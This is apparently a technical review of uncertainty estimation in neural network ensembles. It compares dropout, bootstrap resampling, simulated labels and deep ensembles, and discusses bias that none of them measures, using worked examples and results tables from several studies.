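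Dropout ensembles on CIFAR-100 were also less accurate, which underconfidence cannot explain. A single network was 73.6% accurate without dropout and 73.3% with it, but an ensemble of 20 was 79.2% accurate without dropout and 77.6% with it. Combining networks improved accuracy less when they used dropout, perhaps because their errors were more alike.

In another experiment, Jordahn and colleagues shrank the clouds of SWAG and the Laplace approximation on the two photograph datasets. In almost every case, a smaller cloud gave a higher log-likelihood than the original. With SWAG on CIFAR-10, ensembles of five and ten networks did best with a cloud of intermediate size, which beat both the full cloud that suited a single network and no cloud at all. Jordahn and colleagues propose looking for better ways to combine the networks, and suggest that tuning them jointly might help. They add that bell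 curves, or clouds limited to the last layer, may be poor approximations to the true posterior.

### Detecting unfamiliar data

Enriched ensembles of every size detected unfamiliar data better than plain ones. Jordahn and colleagues tested this by using each ensemble's uncertainty to separate ordinary test data from unfamiliar data, such as photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR networks and sentences from financial news for the SST-2 networks. Small enriched ensembles also predicted familiar data better than plain ones. With ten or twenty networks, enriched ensembles were only slightly better at detection and usually predicted familiar data worse. Dropout ensembles also detected unfamiliar data better than plain ones.

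*VOLTA*, a benchmark by Ray and Srivastava (2026), tested dropout in single networks but included no ensembles of separately trained networks. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each method could distinguish CIFAR-10 test images from those of CIFAR-100. MC dropout with ten passes achieved an AUC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance, and their own method achieved 0.80.

An ensemble that is good at detecting unfamiliar cases is not necessarily good at choosing which cases to refer, or vice versa. Band and colleagues used predictive entropy to try to detect severe cases, which were unfamiliar to the models. The deep ensemble achieved an AUC of 0.57 and the dropout ensemble only 0.38, so the dropout ensemble was usually more certain about severe cases than about familiar ones. It was also usually right about them, because severe disease shows many of the same signs as moderate disease,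 only more strongly. For a clinic that wants to catch errors, being confident and right about most severe cases is better than flagging all of them as unfamiliar.

### How far ensemble size reconciles the results

Ensemble size explains much of the apparent conflict between the results of Band and colleagues on retinal images and those of Jordahn and colleagues. Band and colleagues used ensembles of three networks. Jordahn and colleagues found that dropout helped on all five of their tasks when the ensemble had two networks, and on three of the tasks when it had five. Given this pattern, we would expect dropout to bring a modest gain on familiar retinal images.

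Underconfidence lowers the log-likelihood, but it need not change the order in which cases are referred to a doctor. In the three-network example, the cases on which all three networks agree are the most certain in every row of the table, so the referrals are the same whether each network's confidence is 0.8 or 0.99. The losses that Jordahn and colleagues found in large ensembles therefore do not show that dropout would make referral worse there. But a planner that weighs risk against speed needs the probability itself, not just the order.

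Someone who already has five networks can either add dropout or train five more. On the photograph tasks, the extra networks helped more. With the larger CIFAR-10 network, going from five plain networks to ten raised the log-likelihood by 0.009, while adding dropout to the five raised it by 0.006. On SST-2 and QM9, adding dropout helped about twice as much as doubling the ensemble. Dropout also needs less memory than extra networks. Jordahn and colleagues recommend a larger plain ensemble unless memory is limited, in which case they suggest considering methods such as the last-layer Laplace approximation, which need little extra storage. They add that the enriched ensembles' small gain in detecting unfamiliar data may not justify the extra resources and effort.

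Kahn and colleagues used five networks on their physical robots and 50 in simulation. The benefit of dropout became uncertain at about five networks, and these results suggest that dropout would more often do harm at 50. They also used the higher dropout rate with the larger ensemble, but if the experiments with smaller clouds carry over to dropout, the rate should fall as the ensemble grows. The comparison is indirect, because Kahn and colleagues' planner added the spread of the logits to the mean, while Jordahn and colleagues scored averaged predictions.

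## What resampling the data adds to an ensemble, from 2020 to 2026

Deep ensembles became a standard way to estimate uncertainty, even though their networks, unlike those of Kahn and colleagues, train on the same dataset without resampling. This is puzzling, because comparing such networks does not show how their predictions would have changed with different data.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave practical reasons for leaving resampling out. Resampling helps with models such as linear regression, where training on the same data always gives the same answer. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and random starting weights and shuffled examples already lead the networks to different minima. A bootstrap sample also contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, which can make each network less accurate. In their experiments, resampling made the results worse.

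### How much accuracy resampling costs

Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) had already measured this loss in *Why M Heads are Better than One*. They built ensembles in three ways: with different random starting weights, with the same starting weights but different bootstrap samples, and with both kinds of variation. The table shows the accuracy in per cent on three sets of photographs:

| Task and ensemble size | One network | Random starting weights | Resampling | Both |
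|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four networks | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, four networks | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, five networks (CaffeNet) | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, five networks (Network in Network) | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Adding resampling to random starting weights reduced accuracy on every task, by 1.8 to 4.8 points. In the last row, an ensemble that used only resampling was less accurate than a single network.

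Lee and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from bootstrap resampling to the examples each resample leaves out. When they trained the CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the dataset, accuracy fell by a similar amount without any duplicates.

In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested whether resampling fails to help only because it leaves some examples out of each network's training data. After adjusting for the number of distinct examples, they still found no benefit over simpler methods. They conclude that it is questionable whether randomising the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning.

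These two findings are compatible. Resampling may do harm because it leaves some examples out of each network's training data, but even without that harm, it would not help if the random seeds already make the networks differ enough.

### Why keeping every example does not solve the problem

Jain and Bates used the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives examples random weights but leaves none out, and still lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, single networks averaged 83% accuracy with equal weights and 80% with random ones. On a version of ImageNet with very small images, they averaged 55% and 51%.

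A simple case suggests why. Suppose we estimate the average of n labels with noise variance σ², and give the labels random weights with mean 1 and variance v. The error variance of the weighted average is approximately

(1 + v) σ² / n

so the weighted labels are worth only n/(1 + v) ordinary ones. For both Efron's bootstrap and the Bayesian bootstrap, v is about 1, so each of them halves the effective amount of data.

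More even weights would waste less data and so make each estimate more accurate, but they would also make the spread of the estimates too narrow. The weighted averages vary around the plain average with variance vσ²/n, which equals the true sampling variance σ²/n only when v = 1.

Averaging B such estimates reduces the error variance to (1 + v/B)σ²/n. With v = 1, this is 20% higher than the variance of the plain average for five estimates, but only 2% higher for 50. Resampling should therefore do less harm in large ensembles than in the ensembles of four or five that Lee and colleagues tested. With neural networks, though, some of the loss may remain however large the ensemble is, because a smaller dataset can also cause errors that all the networks share.

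### Predictions for several inputs at once

In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) object that Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles and problems with little noise, and scored the predictions for one input at a time.

A prediction for one input is called a marginal prediction, and a prediction for several labels together is a joint prediction. Suppose an operator wants to know the chance that a robot will make ten trips down a corridor without a collision. In one ensemble, every network predicts a collision probability of 0.1 per trip. In another, half the networks predict 0.01 and half predict 0.19. Both ensembles give an average of 0.1, so they get the same score on any single trip. For ten safe trips, the agreeing networks give a probability of

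0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

and the disagreeing networks give

(0.99¹⁰ + 0.81¹⁰) / 2 = 0.51

The ensembles also give different probabilities after a collision. If every network predicted 0.1, the probability of a collision on the next trip is still 0.1. If the networks disagreed, the collision is strong evidence for those that predicted 0.19, and weighting the networks accordingly raises the probability to 0.18.

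A joint score therefore measures whether the networks disagree by the right amount, which a marginal score can't do because it depends only on their average prediction. This difference matters for the 2017 robots because their planner used the spread of the predictions as well as the mean. Resampling could make the spread more accurate and still show no benefit in a test of average predictions.

Dwaracherla and colleagues compute a joint score by picking two inputs at random and repeating them to make a sequence of ten. They measure the KL divergence between the true distribution of the ten labels and the ensemble's prediction. The repeats matter because knowing one input's label usually helps little in predicting the label of a very different input, so ten unrelated inputs would give almost the same result as a marginal score.

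### Labels that are noisier for some inputs

One study compared three kinds of ensemble: one with different random seeds only, one that also had random prior functions, and one with both prior functions and bootstrapping. In linear regression, the ensemble with only random seeds has no spread because the loss has a single minimum and every model reaches it. Prior functions create a spread, but its size is wrong when some labels are noisier than others.

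The reason is that the variance from prior functions alone is proportional to the square of the correct variance. Suppose a model estimates two unrelated numbers from ten labels each, with a prior variance of 1 for both. The noise variance is 0.1 for the labels of one number and 10 for those of the other. The exact posterior variances are

1 / (1 + 10/0.1) = 0.0099 and 1 / (1 + 10/10) = 0.5

which correspond to standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.71. Changing the size of the prior functions multiplies both estimated variances by the same factor, so no choice makes both right. The size that minimises the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the ensemble's distribution gives standard deviations of 0.07 and 3.6, the latter five times too large.

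Bootstrapping corrects this because changing noisy labels moves an estimate further than changing precise ones. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove that an infinitely large ensemble with prior functions matches the exact posterior if each label also receives random noise of the right size. Choosing that size requires knowing how noisy each label is.

In their experiments with neural networks, they randomised the data differently, with each network keeping each example with probability q and multiplying that example's loss by 1/q. They used CIFAR-10 and the Neural Testbed, a collection of artificial two-class problems generated by random networks. To make some labels noisier than others, they changed a quarter of the labels in one class on the Testbed. On CIFAR-10, they gave a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes a label from the other five.

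The table shows what bootstrapping added to ensembles that already had prior functions:

| Problem | Effect on joint predictions | Effect on marginal predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Testbed, settings tuned for each problem | None | None |
| Testbed, one setting for all problems | Better | None |
| Testbed, some labels changed | Better | No significant effect |
| CIFAR-10, original labels | None, or worse if q = 0.5 | None, or worse if q = 0.5 |
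| CIFAR-10, some labels changed | Better with q = 0.75 or 0.9 | Better with q = 0.9 |

With the original CIFAR-10 labels, the result agrees with that of Nixon and colleagues even on joint predictions, so the objection about noise seems to be the most important of the three. On the Testbed, the benefit was largest for medium-sized training sets. With very little data the prior matters most, and with a lot of data little uncertainty remains.

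The variance v of the weights is (1 − q)/q, which is 1 for q = 0.5 and 0.11 for q = 0.9. By the calculation for averages, q = 0.9 preserves 90% of the effective data but reproduces only 11% of the sampling variance. So the mildest version, the only one to improve both kinds of prediction on CIFAR-10, is far from a full bootstrap. It added some useful variety and lost little accuracy, but the spread of its predictions is not a proper estimate of how much they would change with new data.

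Dwaracherla and colleagues also varied the size of the ensemble on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the labels replaced at random. Bootstrapping could worsen marginal predictions in small ensembles but improved them in larger ones. The researchers did not tune the prior functions in this experiment, so the gain might be smaller in a well-tuned ensemble.

Finally, they tested whether better joint predictions led to better decisions. A program used Thompson sampling to choose repeatedly among four actions whose rewards had different amounts of noise. The ensemble without prior functions or bootstrapping lost far more reward than the others, and the ensemble with both lost the least. The ensemble with both still did best when the one with prior functions alone could give less weight to noisier rewards. But this was a small linear problem with infinitely large ensembles, and a neural network's random seeds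 would have supplied some of the missing variety.

### Simulating new labels

*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) presents a method for including the effect of limited data in uncertainty estimates without making the predictions less accurate. The method is for networks that predict a mean and a variance for a real-valued target. It uses the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new labels from a fitted model instead of resampling the old ones.

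If M networks train on the same data, the variance of their average prediction is

σ²_data + σ²_seed / M

Here σ²_data is the variance due to noise in the labels, and σ²_seed is the variance due to the random seeds. Adding networks reduces only the second term, because all the networks share the same labels. A deep ensemble can be used to estimate σ²_seed but not σ²_data.

To estimate both, the method does the following for each of five networks:

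1. Train the network on the full dataset, and save a copy when 70% of the training is complete.
2. Use the finished network's predicted mean and variance to draw a new random label for every training input.
3. Go back to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of the training with the new labels.
4. Record the difference between the original and the retrained network's predictions.

The average squared difference estimates σ²_data, and the variance among the five original networks estimates σ²_seed. A network retrained from new random weights instead of the saved copy would probably reach a different minimum, and the difference would then include the effect of the seed.

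Suppose the original networks predict distances of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and 1.8 metres, and the retrained ones predict 2.2, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The average squared difference is 0.03, and the variance among the original networks is 0.025. The variance of the average prediction is then 0.03 + 0.025/5 = 0.035. Multiplying its square root by 1.53, the value from the t-distribution for five networks, gives an 80% confidence interval of 2.0 ± 0.29 metres.

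Only the original networks make the predictions, so the accuracy is the same as a deep ensemble's. Training takes 30% more computation, and each uncertainty estimate needs ten passes instead of five.

To test such intervals, one has to know the true answers. Sluijterman and colleagues therefore fitted another kind of model, a random forest, to each of eight benchmark datasets and treated its predictions as the truth. They generated 100 new sets of labels from it and counted how often each method's 80% interval contained the true value. A perfect method would achieve 80% at every input. The table shows the typical gap from 80% in percentage points, which we calculated as the square root of their score:

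| Dataset | Simulated labels | Deep ensemble | Ordinary bootstrap | MC dropout with a learned dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 28 | 33 | 42 | 28 |
| Concrete strength | 16 | 29 | 57 | 39 |
| Building energy | 20 | 26 | 61 | 12 |
| Robot arm | 9 | 8 | 79 | 71 |
| Naval propulsion | 14 | 19 | 77 | 55 |
| Power plant | 29 | 35 | 57 | 60 |
| Yachts | 33 | 37 | 47 | 33 |
| Wine quality | 9 | 16 | 29 | 51 |

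Simulated labels gave better coverage than the deep ensemble on seven of the eight datasets. The setup somewhat favored the deep ensemble, because its interval used the full variance among the networks without dividing it by five. The extra width partly made up for the missing σ²_data.

The results for the ordinary bootstrap are hard to explain. A gap of 79 points means that its intervals for the robot arm almost never contained the truth. They were 0.12 wide on average, compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble, whose coverage was nearly right. The bootstrapped predictions had larger errors, often by about 20%, but this should not make almost every interval miss. The researchers may have built these intervals incorrectly, so the results are weak evidence against the ordinary bootstrap.

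No method had reliable coverage everywhere. If all the networks make the same error at some input, neither new seeds nor simulated labels will reveal it. The simulated labels also depend on the predicted variance, so if a network underestimates the noise, the estimate of σ²_data will also be too low.

### How the effect of the data changes with its amount

Sluijterman and colleagues also measured how the variance from labels and the variance from random seeds change as the training set grows. Using protein measurements, they trained 50 networks on the same labels and another 50 on different simulated labels. With fewer than 5,000 training points, the labels contributed more variance than the seeds. The labels' contribution was still significant in larger datasets. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training points, instead of the 1/N that standard theory predicts.

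On four of the benchmark datasets, they compared the method's estimates with the total variance among 50 networks trained on different labels:

| Dataset | Estimated variance from seeds | Estimated variance from labels | Sum of the estimates | Measured total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 1.52 | 0.91 | 2.43 | 2.44 |
| Concrete strength | 6.45 | 6.02 | 12.47 | 13.03 |
| Building energy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
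| Robot arm | 0.0017 | 0.0016 | 0.0033 | 0.0027 |

They describe the sums as correct to within roughly 10%, but the sum for the robot arm is 22% too high. The variance from labels was 60% to 94% of the variance from seeds, so a deep ensemble left out a large part of the total variance on these problems.

### Why deep ensembles still work well

A common explanation for the success of deep ensembles is that their networks settle in different minima, each fitting the data differently. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* notes that many researchers took this success as a reason to abandon Bayesian methods, but it treats the ensembles themselves as approximate Bayesian averaging. Sluijterman and colleagues object that such accounts do not fully explain why the spread of the networks' predictions should be the right size.

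Jain and Bates address the question by comparing deep ensembles with a bootstrap estimate of mutual information. They first show how mutual information behaves when there is a lot of data. With two classes, it is approximately

I ≈ Var(p̂) / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the true probability and Var(p̂) is the variance of its estimate. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For a robot that collided on 30 of 100 runs, the variance is 0.0021, so the mutual information is 0.0021/0.42 = 0.005 nats. Ten times as many runs would reduce it to a tenth.

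The same variance has a larger effect when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. A standard deviation of 0.02 gives 0.0008 nats at a true probability of 0.5, but 0.0102 nats, about 13 times as much, at a true probability of 0.02.

They then refit the model on many randomly weighted copies of the data and compute the mutual information from the refitted models' predictions. They prove that the ratio of the exact Bayesian value to this bootstrap estimate approaches 1 as the dataset grows. In a simulation with logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, the two values agreed closely.

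The proof requires the model to be well specified, meaning that some setting of the weights gives exactly the right probabilities. It also requires this setting to be identifiable, meaning that no other setting gives the same probabilities. Neural networks break the second condition, because swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, does not change the output. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both conditions are doubtful for deep networks.

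### Separating the seeds from the resampling

To find out how much each source contributes, they train several networks with different seeds on every reweighted dataset. Let p(b, s) be the prediction of the network trained on dataset b with seed s, p̄_b the average over the seeds for that dataset, and p̄ the average over everything. With h as the entropy, the bootstrap estimate is the sum of two parts:

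I_resampling = h(p̄) − average of h(p̄_b) over the datasets

I_seeds = average of h(p̄_b) over the datasets − average of h(p(b, s)) over all the networks

The middle term cancels when we add them, which leaves the usual formula for mutual information. A deep ensemble measures the equivalent of I_seeds, but on the original dataset.

Suppose two networks trained on one dataset predict 0.1 and 0.7, and two trained on another predict 0.3 and 0.9. The averages for the datasets are 0.4 and 0.6, and the overall average is 0.5. This gives

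I_resampling = 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits

I_seeds = 0.971 − 0.675 = 0.296 bits

so the seeds account for 91% of the total. A deep ensemble trained on either dataset would reveal most of the uncertainty.

Jain and Bates trained networks on four tasks and fitted a straight line through the origin to compare the two parts across test inputs. The slope is the typical ratio of I_resampling to I_seeds:

| Task | Training examples | Random starting weights | Seeds per dataset | Reported ratio | Ratio after our correction |
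|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | Whole network | 10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | Whole network | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | Last two layers | 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| News topics | 120,000 | Last layer | 10 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The reported ratios are probably too high, for the same reason that a few dropout masks exaggerate the differences between networks. An average over B seeds still contains 1/B of the seed variance, which looks like an effect of resampling. If mutual information is proportional to variance, as in their approximation, plain averages raise the ratio by about 1/B. The last column shows the ratios after subtracting 0.25 for ImageNet and 0.10 for the other tasks. With this correction, resampling accounts for 10% to 31% of the total, which strengthens their conclusion that the seeds matter more.

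They also compared I_seeds with the estimate from an ordinary deep ensemble. The deep ensemble's values were typically 83% to 94% as large as I_seeds, and the two estimates ranked the test inputs similarly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96.

These results show that deep ensembles capture most of the uncertainty the bootstrap would measure on these tasks, but not that the bootstrap's total is the right amount. The proof requires training to come so close to the single best setting of the weights that the seed hardly matters when the dataset is large. Almost all the uncertainty would then come from resampling. Jain and Bates found the opposite, so their networks were far from the case that the proof covers.

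The ratio also depends on how the networks train. The news networks started from a pretrained language model, and only one of their layers started with random weights. Their ratio was higher than the CIFAR-10 networks' ratio, even though they had more than twice as many training examples. The CIFAR-10 networks made only 15 passes through the data, and longer training might have made them less dependent on their seeds.

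Since resampling takes a lot of computation, Jain and Bates also tried to predict its effect from one trained network. They used influence functions, which estimate how the weights would change if a training example counted for more or less. On handwritten digits, the resulting uncertainty was correlated with that from MC dropout but about a tenth as large. They suspect the method misses the variation between seeds because it trains only one network.

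### Uncertainty that more networks can remove

Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data, because the seeds contribute more to it than the data do. A larger ensemble makes the average prediction more stable but does not reduce the disagreement between individual networks, which mutual information measures.

The formula of Sluijterman and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose the variance from the data is a quarter of the variance from the seeds, as in the corrected ratio for ImageNet. The data then account for only 20% of the variance of a single network's prediction. In the average of five networks, the variance from the seeds falls to a fifth, and the data's share rises to

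0.25 / (0.25 + 0.2) = 56%

With 50 networks, it is 93%. Resampling or simulated labels are therefore more important in a large ensemble for a confidence interval around the average prediction, even if its networks disagree mostly because of their seeds.

A planner that uses disagreement as a warning signal has less to gain from resampling. Converted to standard deviations, the corrected ratios for the four tasks imply that adding resampling to the seeds would increase the spread by 5% to 20%. That increase is small compared with the error in a spread estimated from five networks, which is typically about a third.

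### When resampling is worth its cost

Resampling is more useful when data is scarce or labels are noisy than it is on large image datasets. The 2017 robots learned from little data, especially at the start. Some of their labels might also have been noisy, since the same image and commands can lead to different outcomes if an obstacle moves, although the obstacles in those experiments stood still. Resampling individual examples instead of whole runs probably weakened the benefit.

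An engineer can also avoid most of the loss of accuracy by training one ensemble on the full dataset for the predictions and using resampled networks only to estimate the spread. This takes more computation, but retraining only the last part of each network, as in the method with simulated labels, can keep the increase to 30% in regression.

Joint predictions are the strongest reason to consider resampling on problems with uneven noise. They matter when one decision depends on several uncertain outcomes, such as whether to send a robot down the same corridor ten times, or when a program must choose which action to learn from next. For a single well-labelled photograph, with enough training data, a deep ensemble of the same size is usually better.

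## Unfamiliar inputs on which all the networks agree

If five networks give the same wrong answer, their spread is zero and the planner treats the answer as certain. This is the most dangerous kind of error for a robot, because it gets no signal to slow down. Possible examples are the 2018 robot, whose uncertainty did not rise when pedestrians were uncooperative, and the dropout ensemble that could hardly identify its own errors on the retinal images from India.

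The bootstrap and dropout reveal only errors that change with the data sample, the random seed or the dropout mask. Networks with the same architecture, input features and gaps in their data can all make the same error regardless of sample, seed or mask.

### A cue that every network learns

Suppose every pillar in a robot's training building is red and every clear path is grey. Each image has two features. The first, x₁, is 1 for red and −1 for grey. The second, x₂, describes shape and is fainter: 0.2 for a pillar and −0.2 for a clear path. Each network computes the logit

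f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and trains until f is 6 for a red pillar.

With this formula, each training step changes the weights by a multiple of the image's features. A red pillar has the features (1, 0.2) and a clear path has (−1, −0.2), so every step moves the weights along the same line, and w₁ changes five times as fast as w₂. Training ends near w₁ = 5.8 and w₂ = 1.2. A grey pillar has the features (−1, 0.2), so its logit is about −5.5 and its predicted collision probability is 0.004.

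None of the usual sources of variation reveals the mistake:

- **Resampling** changes how often each image appears but not its features, so the weights still move along the same line.
- **Random starting weights** leave a small trace, because training never changes the part of them at right angles to that line. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1, the logits for the grey pillar have a standard deviation of 0.04.
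- **Dropout** mostly rescales the logit. In the earlier example with 40 weights, a dropout rate of 0.05 gave a spread of 3.6% of the mean, which would be 0.20 here.

With λ = 2, the risk-averse probability is still only 0.006, and under the earlier cost formula the robot drives towards the pillar at 0.49 m/s. The correct logit is about 6, so the error is more than 50 times the spread. Random prior functions, which remedy the bootstrap's lack of a prior, would have to be large to help here. With weights of standard deviation 1, they would add a standard deviation of only 0.39.

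A single grey pillar in the training data would change the result. About 37% of bootstrap samples would leave it out, and networks trained on the samples that included it could learn to rely on shape. If they did, five bootstrapped networks would have an 89% chance of including at least one trained with the grey pillar and one trained without it, and those networks would disagree about grey pillars.

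### Straight lines beyond the data

Networks can also agree on a wrong answer because they extrapolate in the same way. Far from the data, the output of a ReLU network follows a straight line. Suppose several networks learn y = x² from examples with x up to 4. The curve has a slope of 8 there, and each network continues with roughly that slope. At a distance d beyond the data, a line with a slope of 8 is wrong by d². If the networks' slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3, their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3d. The networks therefore disagree more as d increases, but the error grows faster. The standard deviation of their predictions is 30% of the error at d = 1 and 7.5% at d = 4.

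Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured this effect. They trained an ensemble on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from a central point, and tested it at distances absent from its training data. The error was 2.42, and the networks' disagreement was only 9% of that.

In another test, six networks learned sin(x² + y²) from 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the centre, then made predictions at distances up to 4. The true value always lies between −1 and 1, but the ensemble's error was above 4. The standard deviation of the networks' predictions was less than a quarter of the error, so two standard deviations would have covered less than half of the error.

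Rocha and colleagues conclude that no uncertainty estimate added to a fitted network can solve this problem in general. Their alternative, a program that searches through formulas, recovered sin(x² + y²) exactly from the same training data. This works when a short formula exists and the program has the right building blocks, but nobody has such a formula for predicting collisions from camera images.

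### Calibration on distorted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made an early large-scale comparison of how reliable uncertainty estimates remain when the data change. They distorted photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Every method's accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortions grew stronger.

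Ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate and, under strong distortion, the best calibrated. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. MC dropout was worse than the ensembles but better than temperature scaling, which worked well on undistorted images and failed on strongly distorted ones. Good calibration on familiar data usually did not predict good calibration on shifted data.

These results helped establish ensembles as the standard choice, although ensembles also got worse, just more slowly than the other methods. When Ovadia and colleagues tested handwritten-digit classifiers on images that were not digits, most methods still made confident predictions.

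### How much the disagreement itself contributes

The usual explanation for this success was that networks disagree more on unfamiliar data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested it by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction as U = 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of class i. For any ensemble,

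U of the average prediction = average U of the networks + variance between the networks

Suppose two networks give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The networks' individual uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.5, which average 0.34. The variance of their predictions, added up over both classes, is 0.08. The average prediction is 0.7, and its uncertainty is 0.42, the sum of 0.34 and 0.08.

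The researchers trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five networks, and tested them on newly collected and distorted images of the same classes. As expected, the variance between the networks' predictions was higher on these shifted images than on familiar ones. But it was almost the same for familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. The variance rose because the shifted set contained more images on which each network was already uncertain. The networks' disagreement therefore added little to the information in a single network's output.

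Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network. Both had a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The ensemble and the larger network improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.76. Across many models, performance on familiar data predicted performance on shifted data in the same way for single networks, ensembles and MC dropout. Combining different architectures in an ensemble did not change this.

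Ovadia and colleagues had also tried single networks with twice as many filters and found no benefit under moderate or strong distortion. The findings conflict, possibly because Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single network that was equally good on familiar images, whereas a network with twice as many filters may not have matched an ensemble of ten.

The shifted images in the 2022 study still belonged to the training classes, so the results are less informative about a robot that meets an entirely new kind of object. But they do weaken the assumption that disagreement between networks detects unfamiliar inputs that a single network would miss.

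If networks agree too much, one could reward them for disagreeing. Abe and several of the same colleagues tested this on nearly 600 ensembles in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023). Encouraging disagreement could help ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Large networks are already right about most images, so more disagreement often means that some of them move away from the right answer. For example, if two networks both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's Brier score is 0.0002. Lowering one network's probability to 0.5 makes the two disagree but worsens the score to 0.13.

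Rewarding disagreement only on altered images might avoid this harm. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes a method that encourages different predictions on blurred copies of the training images. Its developers chose blurring because an ordinary ensemble of five networks remained confident on images with milder changes, such as a 90-degree rotation. That confidence may have been justified, since turning an aerial photograph does not change what it shows. The designer still has to guess which changes should make predictions less confident.

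### What a variance measures and what it misses

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, explain the problem with a standard result from statistics. For a network that predicts a real number, the expected squared error at one input is

noise + variance + bias²

The noise is the aleatoric part. The variance is how much the prediction would change with a new dataset and a new random seed. The bias is the difference between the true mean and the average prediction over all such datasets and seeds. Jiménez and colleagues count both variance and bias as epistemic uncertainty because better data or a better model could reduce them.

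A deep ensemble measures only the variance from the seeds, and a bootstrapped ensemble adds an estimate of the variance from the data. Neither measures the bias, because the spread of a set of predictions does not depend on how far their average is from the truth. A network that outputs 0 for every input has no variance, however wrong it is. Weight decay and dropout during training can reduce variance while increasing bias, which makes a method look more certain without making it more accurate.

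The bias does not disappear from the uncertainty estimates altogether. A learned noise variance absorbs it, because it matches the average squared error, which is

true noise + (true mean − predicted mean)²

Suppose the true noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.3. The network then learns a noise variance of 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.10, so an error that better training could correct appears as irreducible noise. A planner that uses only the epistemic uncertainty leaves this error out. Using the total uncertainty would include it, but only for inputs similar to those in training, and the grey pillar is unlike them.

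To measure each part, Jiménez and colleagues used an artificial problem in which they knew the true function. It oscillates rapidly at low values of x, where data are scarce. They drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each, which gave a reference value for the variance. The table compares it with the variance that each method reported. We obtained the squared bias by squaring their average bias, which can only understate it:

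| Method | Variance, 100 examples | Squared bias, 100 examples | Variance, 500 examples | Squared bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| MC dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

With 100 examples, the three methods estimated the variance at only 15% to 22% of the reference value, and their squared bias was about three to four times their estimated variance. The estimated variance fell as the dataset grew, even at low x, where the predictions remained clearly wrong.

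The deep ensemble's variance leaves out the part that comes from the data, but this does not fully explain why it is low, because the seeds contributed more than the data to the reference variance at almost every input. Differences in how long the networks trained may also have contributed to the low variance. Each bootstrapped network used a sample of 60% of the data, and this resampling did not visibly increase the spread.

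A test on taxi journeys in New York gave a similar result for resampling. Jiménez and colleagues trained 500 networks on 100 separate parts of the data and estimated a variance of 0.0129, about a quarter of which came from the data. The deep ensemble's estimate was 0.0083 and the bootstrapped ensemble's was 0.0082. MC dropout came closer, at 0.0106, but its variance depends on the chosen dropout rate, so this could be a coincidence.

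Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds in safety-critical work and checking for bias separately. Such estimates are not always lower bounds, however, since one Bayesian method in their artificial test gave a variance of 2.1, about 50 times the reference.

The proof by Jain and Bates does not contradict this argument, because its assumptions, including a well-specified model, rule out lasting bias.

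### Tests that include the bias

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) propose judging uncertainty estimates by the regret, which is the expected loss of a prediction minus that of the best possible prediction. The regret includes bias, so it can be above zero even when all the networks agree. Suppose 40 of 50 people call a picture a cat and the other 10 call it a dog. If every network gives both classes a probability of 0.5, their mutual information is 0, but the regret with logarithmic loss is 0.19 nats.

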